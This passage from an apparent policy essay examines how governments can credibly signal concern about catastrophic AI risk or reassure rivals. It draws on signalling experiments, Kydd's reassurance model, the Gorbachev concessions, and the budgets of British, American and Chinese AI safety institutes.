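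Under Bayes' rule, a small sacrifice can lower an observer's confidence that a government is concerned. Suppose 60% of concerned governments would make a large sacrifice, 20% a small one and 20% none, while 10% of unconcerned governments would make a large one, 40% a small one and 50% none. An observer who starts 30% confident that a government is concerned should be 72% confident after a large sacrifice, 18% after a small one and 15% after none. The small sacrifice lowers confidence because unconcerned governments make it more often than concerned ones, perhaps to quiet their critics without giving up much.

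The inference depends on knowing what the government could have paid. Quek's respondents saw the whole scale, so they knew that 2 was a small part of what X might have spent. Observers of AI policy rarely know the range of possible spending, and a budget that looks small next to an AI company's spending may look large to the ministry that had to fund it.

#### Games with real decisions

Survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong. An earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), studied how sunk costs work in three experiments, including games in which players had money at stake. The experimenter gave some senders high resolve and others low resolve, and senders could pay a sunk cost of 2 to back up a threat. In theory, only high-resolve senders should have paid, and receivers should have given way to those who did.

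Resolved senders paid more often, roughly as the theory predicts. Receivers gave way about equally often whether or not the sender had paid. Even when a threat had cost the sender nothing, 51% of receivers gave way in the online game and 56% did in a laboratory at MIT.

People may not draw the inference that sunk-cost signalling depends on, or a cost of 2 may have seemed half-hearted. The 2017 survey supports the second explanation, because a sunk cost of 10 did change respondents' minds, though none of them had to act on their opinions. Either way, a rival may ignore a modest sum that a government spends to show its concern.

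#### From threats to AI

These experiments are about threats, but a state that shows concern about AI is usually trying to reassure. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people judge AI policy the same way, a safety measure would have to cost more than a threat does to be equally convincing.

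Quek also asked a different question. Respondents judged whether X would do something, while an observer of China or the United States wants to know whether the government fears a catastrophe. The countries in the experiment were unnamed, whereas real observers already have opinions about Beijing and Washington. Respondents also learned the exact cost to X. The cost of a real safety measure is usually the hardest thing to estimate, because it depends on what else the government gains from the measure.

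### Sorting examples from AI policy

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well, but not sunk or installment costs, which a state incurs even if it keeps its word. Several of their examples have related problems.

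Unilateral statements of AI policy, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test AI models can tie a state's hands, but only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. A government can vote for a United Nations resolution on safe AI and ignore it the next day, usually without penalty, so most such votes are cheap talk. Commitments to test models are more specific, which makes a breach easier to see. But companies' poor record of keeping the Seoul commitments suggests that the penalty for a breach is small.

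The examples of sunk costs are licensing and registration rules for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities. A testing facility is a sunk cost as long as it has no other use. Most of the cost of a licensing rule comes in later years, as companies wait for approval and officials process applications. In Quek's terms it is mainly an installment cost, which the government can end by repealing the rule.

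CSET's examples of installment costs fit better. They include continuing work to verify what AI systems do and tools to account for the chips in data centres. Both require years of payments, though a later government could cut them.

Investment in interpretable AI models is classed as a reducible cost because it may pay for itself. But a model that engineers understand is useful to careful and reckless governments alike. If both would recover the money, the investment simply costs less than it appears to. It would be a reducible cost in Quek's sense only if the return depended on restraint, for instance if a country redesigned its models to meet a safety standard and profited only as long as it enforced that standard.

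Imbrie and his co-authors recognise that the categories are hard to apply. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. But a cost that a government accepts without thinking of its audience can be better evidence than one it accepts for show, because the government has no reason to exaggerate when it isn't trying to impress anyone.

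### Are AI safety institutes evidence of concern?

Britain, the United States and China have each set up a body to study the risks of advanced AI, and each presents that body as its contribution to international work on AI safety or standards. These bodies need funding every year, so their costs are mostly installment costs.

| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) |
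| **Form** | Research directorate of a ministry | Centre within the national standards agency | Network of existing institutions |
| **Money** | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | About $10–15 million in 2026, with $28 million planned for 2027 | No budget of its own in 2025 |
| **Testing** | Tests advanced models | Tests advanced models | Leaves testing to its members |
| **Other benefits** | Wider use of AI, and contact with leading companies and governments | Foreign sales of American AI | A voice in international talks |

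#### Britain

The British figures come from DSIT (2025), the science and technology ministry to which the institute belongs. They are plans, and the ministry reserves the right to move money away from programmes that underperform. It describes the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. The sum stays flat until 2030, so inflation will reduce what it buys, while the ministry's total research budget will grow faster than inflation. These figures therefore don't show rising concern.

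The AI Security Institute calls itself the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It studies what models can do, tests ways to reduce the risks, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Its findings can embarrass a company, but because it is not a regulator, they cannot by themselves keep a model off the market.

The institute also brings Britain benefits that an unconcerned government would want. Its £240 million for the four years from 2026 is part of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan to develop and spread AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same settlement provides up to £500 million for a new unit to build Britain's own AI capacity. When the institute offered £5 million in research grants, ministers said the work would raise public confidence and lead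 to wider use of AI across the economy, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute also helps Britain diplomatically by keeping it in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, according to Taylor (2026) in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

These benefits lower the institute's net cost, and the strength of the evidence depends on that net cost. Suppose British ministers who don't fear a catastrophe would value the public confidence, contacts and prestige at £50 million a year. Keeping the institute would then cost them a net £10 million, and they would do it for a fairly small diplomatic reward. If they valued those benefits at £20 million, the net cost would be £40 million, and the spending would be much better evidence of concern. Nobody outside the government knows which figure is closer.

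A rough estimate has to allow for both. If 70% of concerned British governments and 45% of unconcerned ones would have funded the institute at this level, an observer who was 30% confident that the government was concerned should become 40% confident after seeing the funding. The funding is therefore stronger evidence than Britain's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, but much weaker than the institute's reputation might suggest.

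#### The United States

CAISI, the renamed American AI safety institute, has much less money than its British counterpart. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, out of at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, the national standards agency. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million by including a loan from a government technology fund, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

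President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. NIST now plans to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The stated purposes are to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad, and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A government that dismissed the risk of losing control of AI could have asked for the same sum for the same reasons.

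But officials write budget justifications to persuade the White House and Congress, so the wording shows what they think will work and only indirectly what they fear. An official who was worried about catastrophe and wanted money from this administration would also have written about dominance. Still, the easiest argument for treating the increase as evidence of concern fails, because the spending has an obvious industrial purpose.

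The centre's work has also become harder for outsiders to see. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on the most advanced models. Budd (2026) noted that a presidential order earlier that month had given related tasks to the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies. Unpublished tests may still make Americans safer, but they are a weaker signal because a rival cannot learn much from a cost it cannot observe. Budd's argument for publishing was mainly commercial. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

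#### China

CnAISDA's lack of money and staff in 2025 is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because the institute was built out of existing bodies. The best account of why it took this form is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. It describes a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. The coalition's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and its Chinese name means "network". This arrangement saved the government from having to choose among rival institutions. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies.

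CnAISDA's own accounts also leave out what its members spend. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member, and Concordia AI published a detailed plan for managing the risks of advanced models, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward, though from a low base compared with Britain and the United States. A fair comparison would include China's spending on such work but exclude tests that serve other purposes, such as members' checks on whether a model's answers could harm China's national image.

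CnAISDA's activities are the strongest evidence against reading it as a sign of concern. Singer and colleagues found that its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and that it shows few signs of testing models or restraining Chinese companies. They conclude that the government probably supports it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA's leading experts do seem worried about catastrophe, but the government decided how much to spend, and it could join the talks while spending almost nothing.

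Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models how an entry fee can screen out unreliable states. A state first chooses whether to join an institution, others then decide whether to cooperate with it, and finally it cooperates or cheats. Suppose a reliable state values cooperation at 8 and an unreliable one at 3. Cheating is worth 12 to either, but the institution's penalty of 6 reduces that to 6, so the reliable state cooperates and the unreliable one cheats. A fee between 6 and 8 therefore admits only the reliable state. Below 6, unreliable states may join as well, and above 8, nobody joins.

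A country gives up almost nothing to join the discussions among AI safety institutes if it can do so by giving existing bodies a new collective name. The members could make joining more demanding by admitting only institutes that publish tests of their own country's most advanced models. China and the United States would then both have to accept some embarrassment for their companies, and the United States would fail the condition if CAISI has stopped publishing.

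### How much can a small budget show?

Even if every pound spent on an institute bought only safety, the sums are too small to reveal more than slight concern. Suppose British leaders valued the loss from an AI catastrophe at £1 trillion, about a third of what their country produces in a year. By the earlier definition of concern, they should be willing to spend £60 million a year to cut the probability by as little as 0.006 percentage points. Both leaders who thought the danger remote and leaders who were very worried about it could easily justify that. The budget therefore sets a minimum for their concern but gives little indication of how far above the minimum they are.

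A government reveals more about its concern when it delays a profitable model from one of its own companies. CSET noted that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the American government test unreleased models for cybersecurity and national security risks. If officials then held back a leading model for even a few weeks, the lost business could easily exceed CAISI's annual budget. The government has also evaluated and approved the release of advanced models such as OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, but CSET says the process lacks transparency. Until outsiders know how often officials have refused or delayed a release, and why, they cannot tell whether the United States has given up anything by running these checks.

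## How can a state reassure a rival without exposing itself?

A government that delays a profitable model shows that it takes AI risk seriously, but a rival considering a joint slowdown also wants to know whether that government would keep to the agreement. Yoder describes reassurance as an attempt to signal that two states' goals are compatible, so that they can avoid conflict. The steps that would most convince a rival are often the most dangerous for the state taking them. If the United States tried to prove its good faith by halting training of its most advanced models and China carried on, the United States could lose its lead.

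### The security dilemma

States can threaten each other without meaning to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but any fleet strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. AI creates similar problems. A model that helps a country's engineers find and repair flaws in their own software can find the same flaws in a rival's.

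Jervis uses the stag hunt to show how states that all want peace can still end up arming. A hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to leave too. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then expect that hunter to leave. Planners may not even consider the best outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, but didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

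Jervis thinks the fear of cooperating with a state that cheats drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a vulnerable one has to act at the first sign of danger. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Likewise, people who disagree about restraint in AI may agree about China's intentions but disagree about how much harm a six-month Chinese lead would do.

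### Kydd's model

Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out and tested a version of Kydd's model in which two states interact twice. Each state is either benign, meaning it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, meaning it prefers exploitation.

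| | Both cooperate | It defects and the other cooperates | Both defect | It cooperates and the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign state's payoff** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Hostile state's payoff** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The game runs as follows:

1. Each state learns its own type. It knows only that the other is benign with probability *t*, which is its level of trust.
2. Both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Their payoffs are those in the table multiplied by *α*, so *α* measures the stakes of the first round relative to the second.
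3. Each state sees what the other did.
4. Both choose again, this time for the full payoffs.

If the states met only once, a benign state would cooperate only if *t* were above one half. At 30% trust, two benign states would both defect and get 0, although both would prefer to cooperate and get 2.

The first round can solve this problem by producing a separating equilibrium, in which benign states cooperate and hostile ones defect. A benign state then cooperates in the second round only if both states cooperated in the first. This works only if neither type would gain by copying the other.

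A benign state that cooperates in the first round gets 2*α* and later 2 if the other state is benign, and loses *α* if it is hostile. If it defects, it gets *α* from a benign state and nothing later, because the other takes it for a hostile one. It therefore cooperates if:

*t*(2*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α* > *tα*, so *α* must be below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

A hostile state that defects in the first round gets 2*α* from a benign state and nothing later. If it cooperates in order to deceive, it gets *α* from a benign state and later 2 by exploiting it, but loses *α* to a hostile state. It therefore defects if:

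2*tα* > *t*(*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α*, so *α* must be above 2*t*

When trust (*t*) is below one half, the first-round stakes must therefore be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second-round stakes. At *t* = 1/3, that range is from two-thirds to twice the second-round stakes.

| Trust *t* | Lowest *α* that works | Highest *α* that works |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| **10%** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
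| **20%** | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| **30%** | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| **One third** | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| **40%** | 0.80 | 4.00 |

If the first-round stakes are too low, cooperation proves little, because a hostile state gives up little by cooperating and can betray the other state's trust later, when more is at stake. If the stakes are too high, even a benign state won't risk cooperating with a state that may be hostile. Between these limits, a benign state cooperates despite the risk, while a hostile one prefers to take what it can at once. For example, with *t* at 1/3 and *α* at 1, a benign state expects 0.67 from cooperating in the first round and 0.33 from defecting, while a hostile state expects the reverse.

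Offensive realists, who believe that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst, call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that real states ever find stakes that are just right. In the model, a suitable range always exists, because 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) is always larger than 2*t*. Deeply distrustful states have to start with less at stake. But at 5% trust the highest workable stakes are only 11% above the lowest, and no government can measure the stakes of a treaty that precisely.

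The model has another equilibrium, in which everyone defects in both rounds. Yoder and Haynes leave it out of their analysis, as Kydd did, because they think it unrealistic that states that trust each other enough to cooperate would settle for it. This equilibrium is harder to rule out between Washington and Beijing, because a benign government that expects its rival to refuse every overture has no reason to make one.

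A state can widen the range of workable *α* by limiting what it would lose in the first round if its rival cheated. If that loss is halved and the other payoffs stay the same, the highest workable value at 30% trust rises from 1.5 to 12. The lowest rises only from 0.6 to about 0.92, because imitation also becomes less risky for a hostile state. The best steps for reassurance are therefore those that would deprive a hostile state of a real chance to exploit its rival but would do an honest state little harm if the rival cheated.

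### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. Each game paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. The players knew their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being benign. The second round paid up to $1, and *α* took six values from 0.2 to 2. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were.

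Signals became more informative as the stakes rose. Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of players were benign, as the three levels of trust suggest, they were less than 1.5 times as likely as other players to send a cooperative signal at the lowest stakes, and 5 to 6 times as likely at the highest. An observer who started 30% confident that a player was benign should have ended below 40% after a cooperative signal at the lowest stakes and at about 70% after one at the highest.

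But benign players also sent fewer signals as the stakes rose. Pairs of benign players therefore cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts, but they cooperated much less often than it predicts. Under the model, benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust taken together, the highest cooperation rate at any stakes was just over 40%, and even with high trust it never exceeded 54%. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

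Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. When cooperating in the first round would have been the better choice, benign players defected 43% of the time. With high trust and an *α* of 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents over the game, and defecting earned 65. The players who defected then also learned less from a partner who cooperated. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated.

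Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people behave. Governments might do better than students, because they can talk to each other and take expert advice. But governments have to guess the level of trust and the stakes, which the students knew exactly. A wrong choice also cost a student less than a dollar or two, and a leader who fears for the country's survival may be even more reluctant to take the first step.

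### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985 and set out to convince the United States that his country was no longer a threat. One of his first steps was to suspend Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. American officials dismissed the suspension as propaganda. A hostile leader could have ordered the same pause and resumed testing at any time, so the stakes were probably too low to reassure them.

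Gorbachev's later steps were riskier. In December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side let the other's inspectors verify this. The risk was substantial but not overwhelming, because both countries kept most of their nuclear weapons and could still have deterred an attack if the other had cheated. A year later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A leader who hoped to dominate Western Europe would have lost far more from these steps than a leader without that aim.

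The main objection is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the contest. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) found that economic decline put much more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than earlier accounts had assumed. Changes in how the world economy organised production added to that pressure by giving Moscow reasons to engage with the West. Brooks and Wohlforth looked closely at hardline officials, who faced the same decline but resisted Gorbachev's ideas, and concluded that the effects of those ideas largely reflected the country's changing material position.

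Wohlforth argues separately that standard realist theory predicts Moscow's retreat, because appeasing a stronger rival was the best response to relative decline. Some of the retreat also began before Gorbachev. Trachtenberg recounts in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that earlier leaders had capped the growth of military spending and, in 1980–81, privately abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to use force to keep its allies communist. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English replies that the economic explanation neglects the influence of the "new thinkers" whom Gorbachev led.

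The two sides disagree, in effect, about how many hostile leaderships would have made the same concessions. Suppose 80% of benign leaderships would have made them, and an observer was initially 30% confident that Moscow was benign. If only 10% of hostile leaderships would have made them, the observer's confidence should have risen to 77%. If economic pressure would have forced half of hostile leaderships to make them, it should have risen to only 41%.

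Weakness explains some concessions better than others. Cutting troops saved money directly. Admitting American inspectors saved money only by making a treaty possible, and it gave up secrecy that a hostile leadership would have valued highly. The inspections are therefore better evidence of benign intent than the troop cuts, although the cuts were larger. If a country short of advanced chips offers to slow AI development, the offer may likewise reflect weakness rather than benign intent.

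### Ranking steps on AI by their stakes

If the second round of Kydd's game is an agreement to limit the most advanced AI, a benign state is one that prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead while its rival holds back. A government may have that preference because it fears the technology, because it has little wish to dominate its rival, or both. From a successful signal, the rival can therefore infer that the government's fear outweighs its ambition, but not how strong either is. A government whose aims conflict with its rival's can still be benign in this sense if it fears the technology enough.

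The steps below run roughly from the lowest stakes to the highest.

| Step | What an honest state risks if its rival cheats | What a hostile state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing reports of AI incidents** | Embarrassment, and clues to its weaknesses | Very little, since it can leave out the worst incidents |
| **Sharing methods for testing models** | Helping its rival to build dangerous capabilities | Some technical knowledge |
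| **Testing each other's released models** | Revealing flaws that its rival could exploit | The chance to hide what those models can do |
| **Giving notice of large training runs** | Revealing its plans, so that its rival speeds up | The advantage of surprise |
| **Accepting inspection of large training runs** | Losing trade secrets, and revealing the location of important data centres | The chance to race secretly at the inspected sites |

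Incident reports are a sensible place to start because they expose so little, but for the same reason they can't show whether a state would keep a serious agreement. At 30% trust, the stakes of the first step must be at least 60% of the stakes of what follows. Suppose a joint limit on training has stakes of 100, incident reports 2 and inspections 70. Incident reports would give an *α* of 0.02, so a hostile state would willingly send them too. Inspections would give 0.7, which is within the workable range. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 may still help both countries deal with accidents.

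Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that working out how to test for a capability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. He suggests choosing techniques that improve safety much more than performance. A country should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If direct exchanges are too risky, he says, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing.

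Inspection exposes secrets, but it also helps a state discover that its rival is cheating before the rival has gained much. This reduces the harm from misplaced trust, which Jervis regarded as the main source of the dilemma. Early discovery also reduces what a cheat can gain, so a reassuring step has to be somewhat larger to deter a hostile state from imitating an honest one.

How much inspections reassure a rival, and how much they expose, depends on which sites inspectors may visit. A hostile state that opens three declared data centres and trains its best model in a fourth has given up very little. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out secret data centres might require outsiders to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Such access would be much better evidence than a tour of declared sites, but it would also reveal more to a rival planning an attack. Inspectors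 could reduce that risk by using equipment that both countries had examined and that could report only agreed information, such as how many chips a training run used.

### Safety measures at home

A government may be able to start with changes that its rival can't exploit. In December 1986, a year before the missile treaty, Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. How much this helped or hurt Gorbachev politically in Moscow depended very little on what Washington did next. Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms cuts for building trust between rivals. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* explains that these policies give evidence of a state's intentions abroad without leaving it open to exploitation.

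A small change to Kydd's model shows the advantage. In the new first round, each state chooses whether to adopt a domestic measure that a benign state wants for its own sake and that lowers a hostile state's payoff by *c*, whatever the other side does. A hostile state that adopts the measure can gain 2 in the second round by exploiting a benign state, which it meets with probability *t*. Its expected gain is 2*t*, or 0.6 at 30% trust, so it won't adopt the measure if *c* is higher than that. A benign state risks nothing by adopting the measure, so there is no upper limit on its size, and even a very large reform can be a safe first step between states that hardly trust each other.

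Reassuring a rival safely is harder with AI, partly because the rival must be unable to exploit the measure. Protecting models from theft, preparing for accidents and stopping chatbots from helping to make biological weapons all benefit a country whatever its rival does. Delaying its best models is riskier, because the rival can use the delay to catch up. A law that requires a week of testing carries little of that risk, but requiring a year of testing is close to delaying the models outright.

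Second, the measure must be one that a hostile state would dislike. A government that planned to dominate others with AI would still want to protect its models from theft and make them obey it. Such precautions can show that a government understands the risk, but they give a rival little reason to relax. A legal limit on using AI for attacks would be more reassuring, since it would deny an aggressive government something that a peaceful one doesn't want.

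#### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan's proposal, published in July 2026, relies on domestic action because he thinks strong binding agreements are probably impossible for now. Under "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each reduce the risks for its own security, regardless of what the other did. They would share some information about new threats and ways to detect and limit dangerous capabilities. Officials could discuss the sensitive subjects, and non-governmental experts could discuss the rest. American researchers have more experience with technical work on advanced AI safety, while Chinese officials have more with registering and testing models under detailed rules.

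The plan avoids the security dilemma because it doesn't ask either country to depend on the other's restraint. Sheehan hopes the talks will give each side confidence in the other's understanding of the technology and its risks, though he doesn't expect them to create trust in the other's intentions. If Chinese officials said that they took a danger "very seriously", Americans couldn't simply believe them, but a long technical discussion would often show whether they had thought hard about it and begun to build safeguards. Officials who had done no work on the problem would struggle to answer detailed questions. Expertise would therefore be an index in Jervis's sense, but only of understanding, and Sheehan accepts that it doesn't guarantee action.

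He also insists that the United States should not loosen its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety measures, because half-hearted concessions wouldn't make AI safe. Rewarding the measures would also make them weaker evidence of concern, as happened with the testing law.

The drawback of this caution is that parallel action can't secure limits that work only if both countries accept them. Sheehan calls the plan modest and accepts that it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

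### A proposal for American restraint

China may also need reassurance from the United States, though American officials usually ask how China could reassure them. Patell and Guest describe a case in which the United States is about to acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI, and a rival might attack first because it fears being defenceless later.

This is an extreme version of Kydd's problem, because the second round is worth so much more than anything the United States could risk beforehand. In the model's terms, *α* is close to zero, so an aggressive government would match any gesture that a restrained one would be willing to make. The United States would do better to reduce what an aggressive government could gain in the second round, and Patell and Guest propose several ways to do this. The strongest, which they call foreclosure guarantees, are actions that would make it difficult or impossible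 for the United States to attack.

One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI models should behave. This would be a weak signal if officials could easily remove the passage, and a much stronger one if every American model reliably refused to help with an attack on another country. But developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably. Even if they did, rivals would have to confirm that nobody had altered the models and that no secret ones existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still produce scientific discoveries that people could later turn into weapons.

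Another option is what the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler calls an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would need to be sure that the United States couldn't remove the restriction, and that such weapons made up a large enough share of its arsenal. Both sides would also have an incentive to deceive the system that determined whether an attack had begun. A weapon that switched itself off outside a defined area would be easier to trust, because it would only have to detect its own location.

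A version of escrow might be more practical. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would remain useful while they served as security, so the arrangement could continue indefinitely. The United States could still lose the chips if the host acted on a false accusation, and an aggressive United States might try to capture them as it attacked.

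Changes to American law would expose the country less. Congress could require presidents to consult it before any first strike, or close the exceptions that let them delay telling its intelligence committees about covert operations. The wording would matter, since a brief attack by autonomous systems might have fallen outside one earlier bill, which covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Some reassurances could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted special rules for weapons designed by AI, rivals might infer that it would soon have such weapons.

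Patell and Guest doubt that any of these measures would be enough on its own if a rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to abuse it. But real governments are much less certain, so weaker evidence may be enough. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 40 by starting a war to prevent this. It would attack only if it put the chance of American domination above 40%. If it were certain that the United States would get such powerful AI, the United States would have to show enough restraint to persuade it that the chance of abuse was below 40%. If it put the chance of the United States getting such AI at 50%, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of abuse below 80%.

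## What else could explain the same behaviour?

A government that calls for restraint on AI, refuses to slow down or tests chatbots before their launch may have reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Yoder argues that such rival explanations make it harder for a state to reassure others than to show that it is willing to fight. States exaggerate how far their aims conflict with a rival's when they make threats, and how compatible those aims are when they offer reassurance. Yoder describes three barriers to reassurance: rising states have reason to seem cooperative whatever their aims, honest signals are often costly even to honest states, and outsiders often can't tell which of a state's aims an act serves. Yoder is writing about friendly intent, but these barriers also make it hard to judge a state's concern about catastrophic AI risk.

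### Who gains from a slowdown?

A rising state with hostile aims does better to cooperate while it is weak, because revealing those aims would provoke stronger states into holding it back. In the early 2000s China mostly worked within institutions led by the United States. American observers couldn't tell whether Beijing accepted those institutions or was protecting its economic growth until it could challenge them, so Washington hedged. A rising state's threats, by contrast, are easier to believe, because if it is willing to fight now, it will be even more willing later.

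A government whose companies are behind in AI might likewise support limits now and abandon them once its companies took the lead. It may also want the limits because they hold back the leader. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 6 to the state that is behind, because the leader stops pulling away, and −6 to the leader. A concerned government also values the added safety at 8, as in the example of the testing law. The slowdown is then worth the following to each government.

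| | Concerned | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| **State that is behind** | 14 | 6 |
| **State that is ahead** | 2 | −6 |

Any government that was behind in AI development would call for this slowdown, whether or not it was concerned about catastrophic risk. The call is therefore evidence of concern only if the state is ahead, since only a concerned government would then make it.

But not every slowdown helps the state that is behind. A cap on model capability lets that state catch up, while an agreement that freezes both countries at their current levels keeps it behind. A state that is gaining on the leader and expects to overtake it would oppose a freeze for much the same reason the leader would.

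#### China's position in late 2026

On this reasoning, a cynical Chinese government might have welcomed a slowdown, since Trump was saying that the United States led in AI and American controls were limiting the chips that Chinese companies could buy. Yet Beijing rejected the worldwide slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "Development is paramount."

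Even a Chinese government concerned about catastrophic AI risk could have rejected Amodei's proposal. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China would have had to slow down while the United States further restricted Chinese access to computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation on safety would look like on those terms.

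Beijing also had no offer to accept. On 13 September, Trump played down calls for a slowdown. The next day, China's foreign ministry answered a question about an essay by Amodei, the head of a company, and gave up nothing by dismissing it.

The rejection is more useful as evidence about why Xi calls for human control of AI. If Beijing wanted to frighten the United States into stopping, it should have welcomed the proposed slowdown and objected only to the chip controls. Because Trump already opposed the slowdown, Beijing could have done this without having to slow down itself. Chinese state media had not always treated the idea as hostile. In February, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi subtitled "Better slow than sorry". One interview isn't government policy, but it suggests that Beijing objected in September partly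 because of who was proposing the slowdown and on what terms.

Official warnings continued after the rejection. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but the journal did not call for slowing down. A government could have approved that article because it feared AI but expected the United States to exploit any restraint, or because it wanted to look responsible while it caught up.

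#### The leader who dismisses the risk

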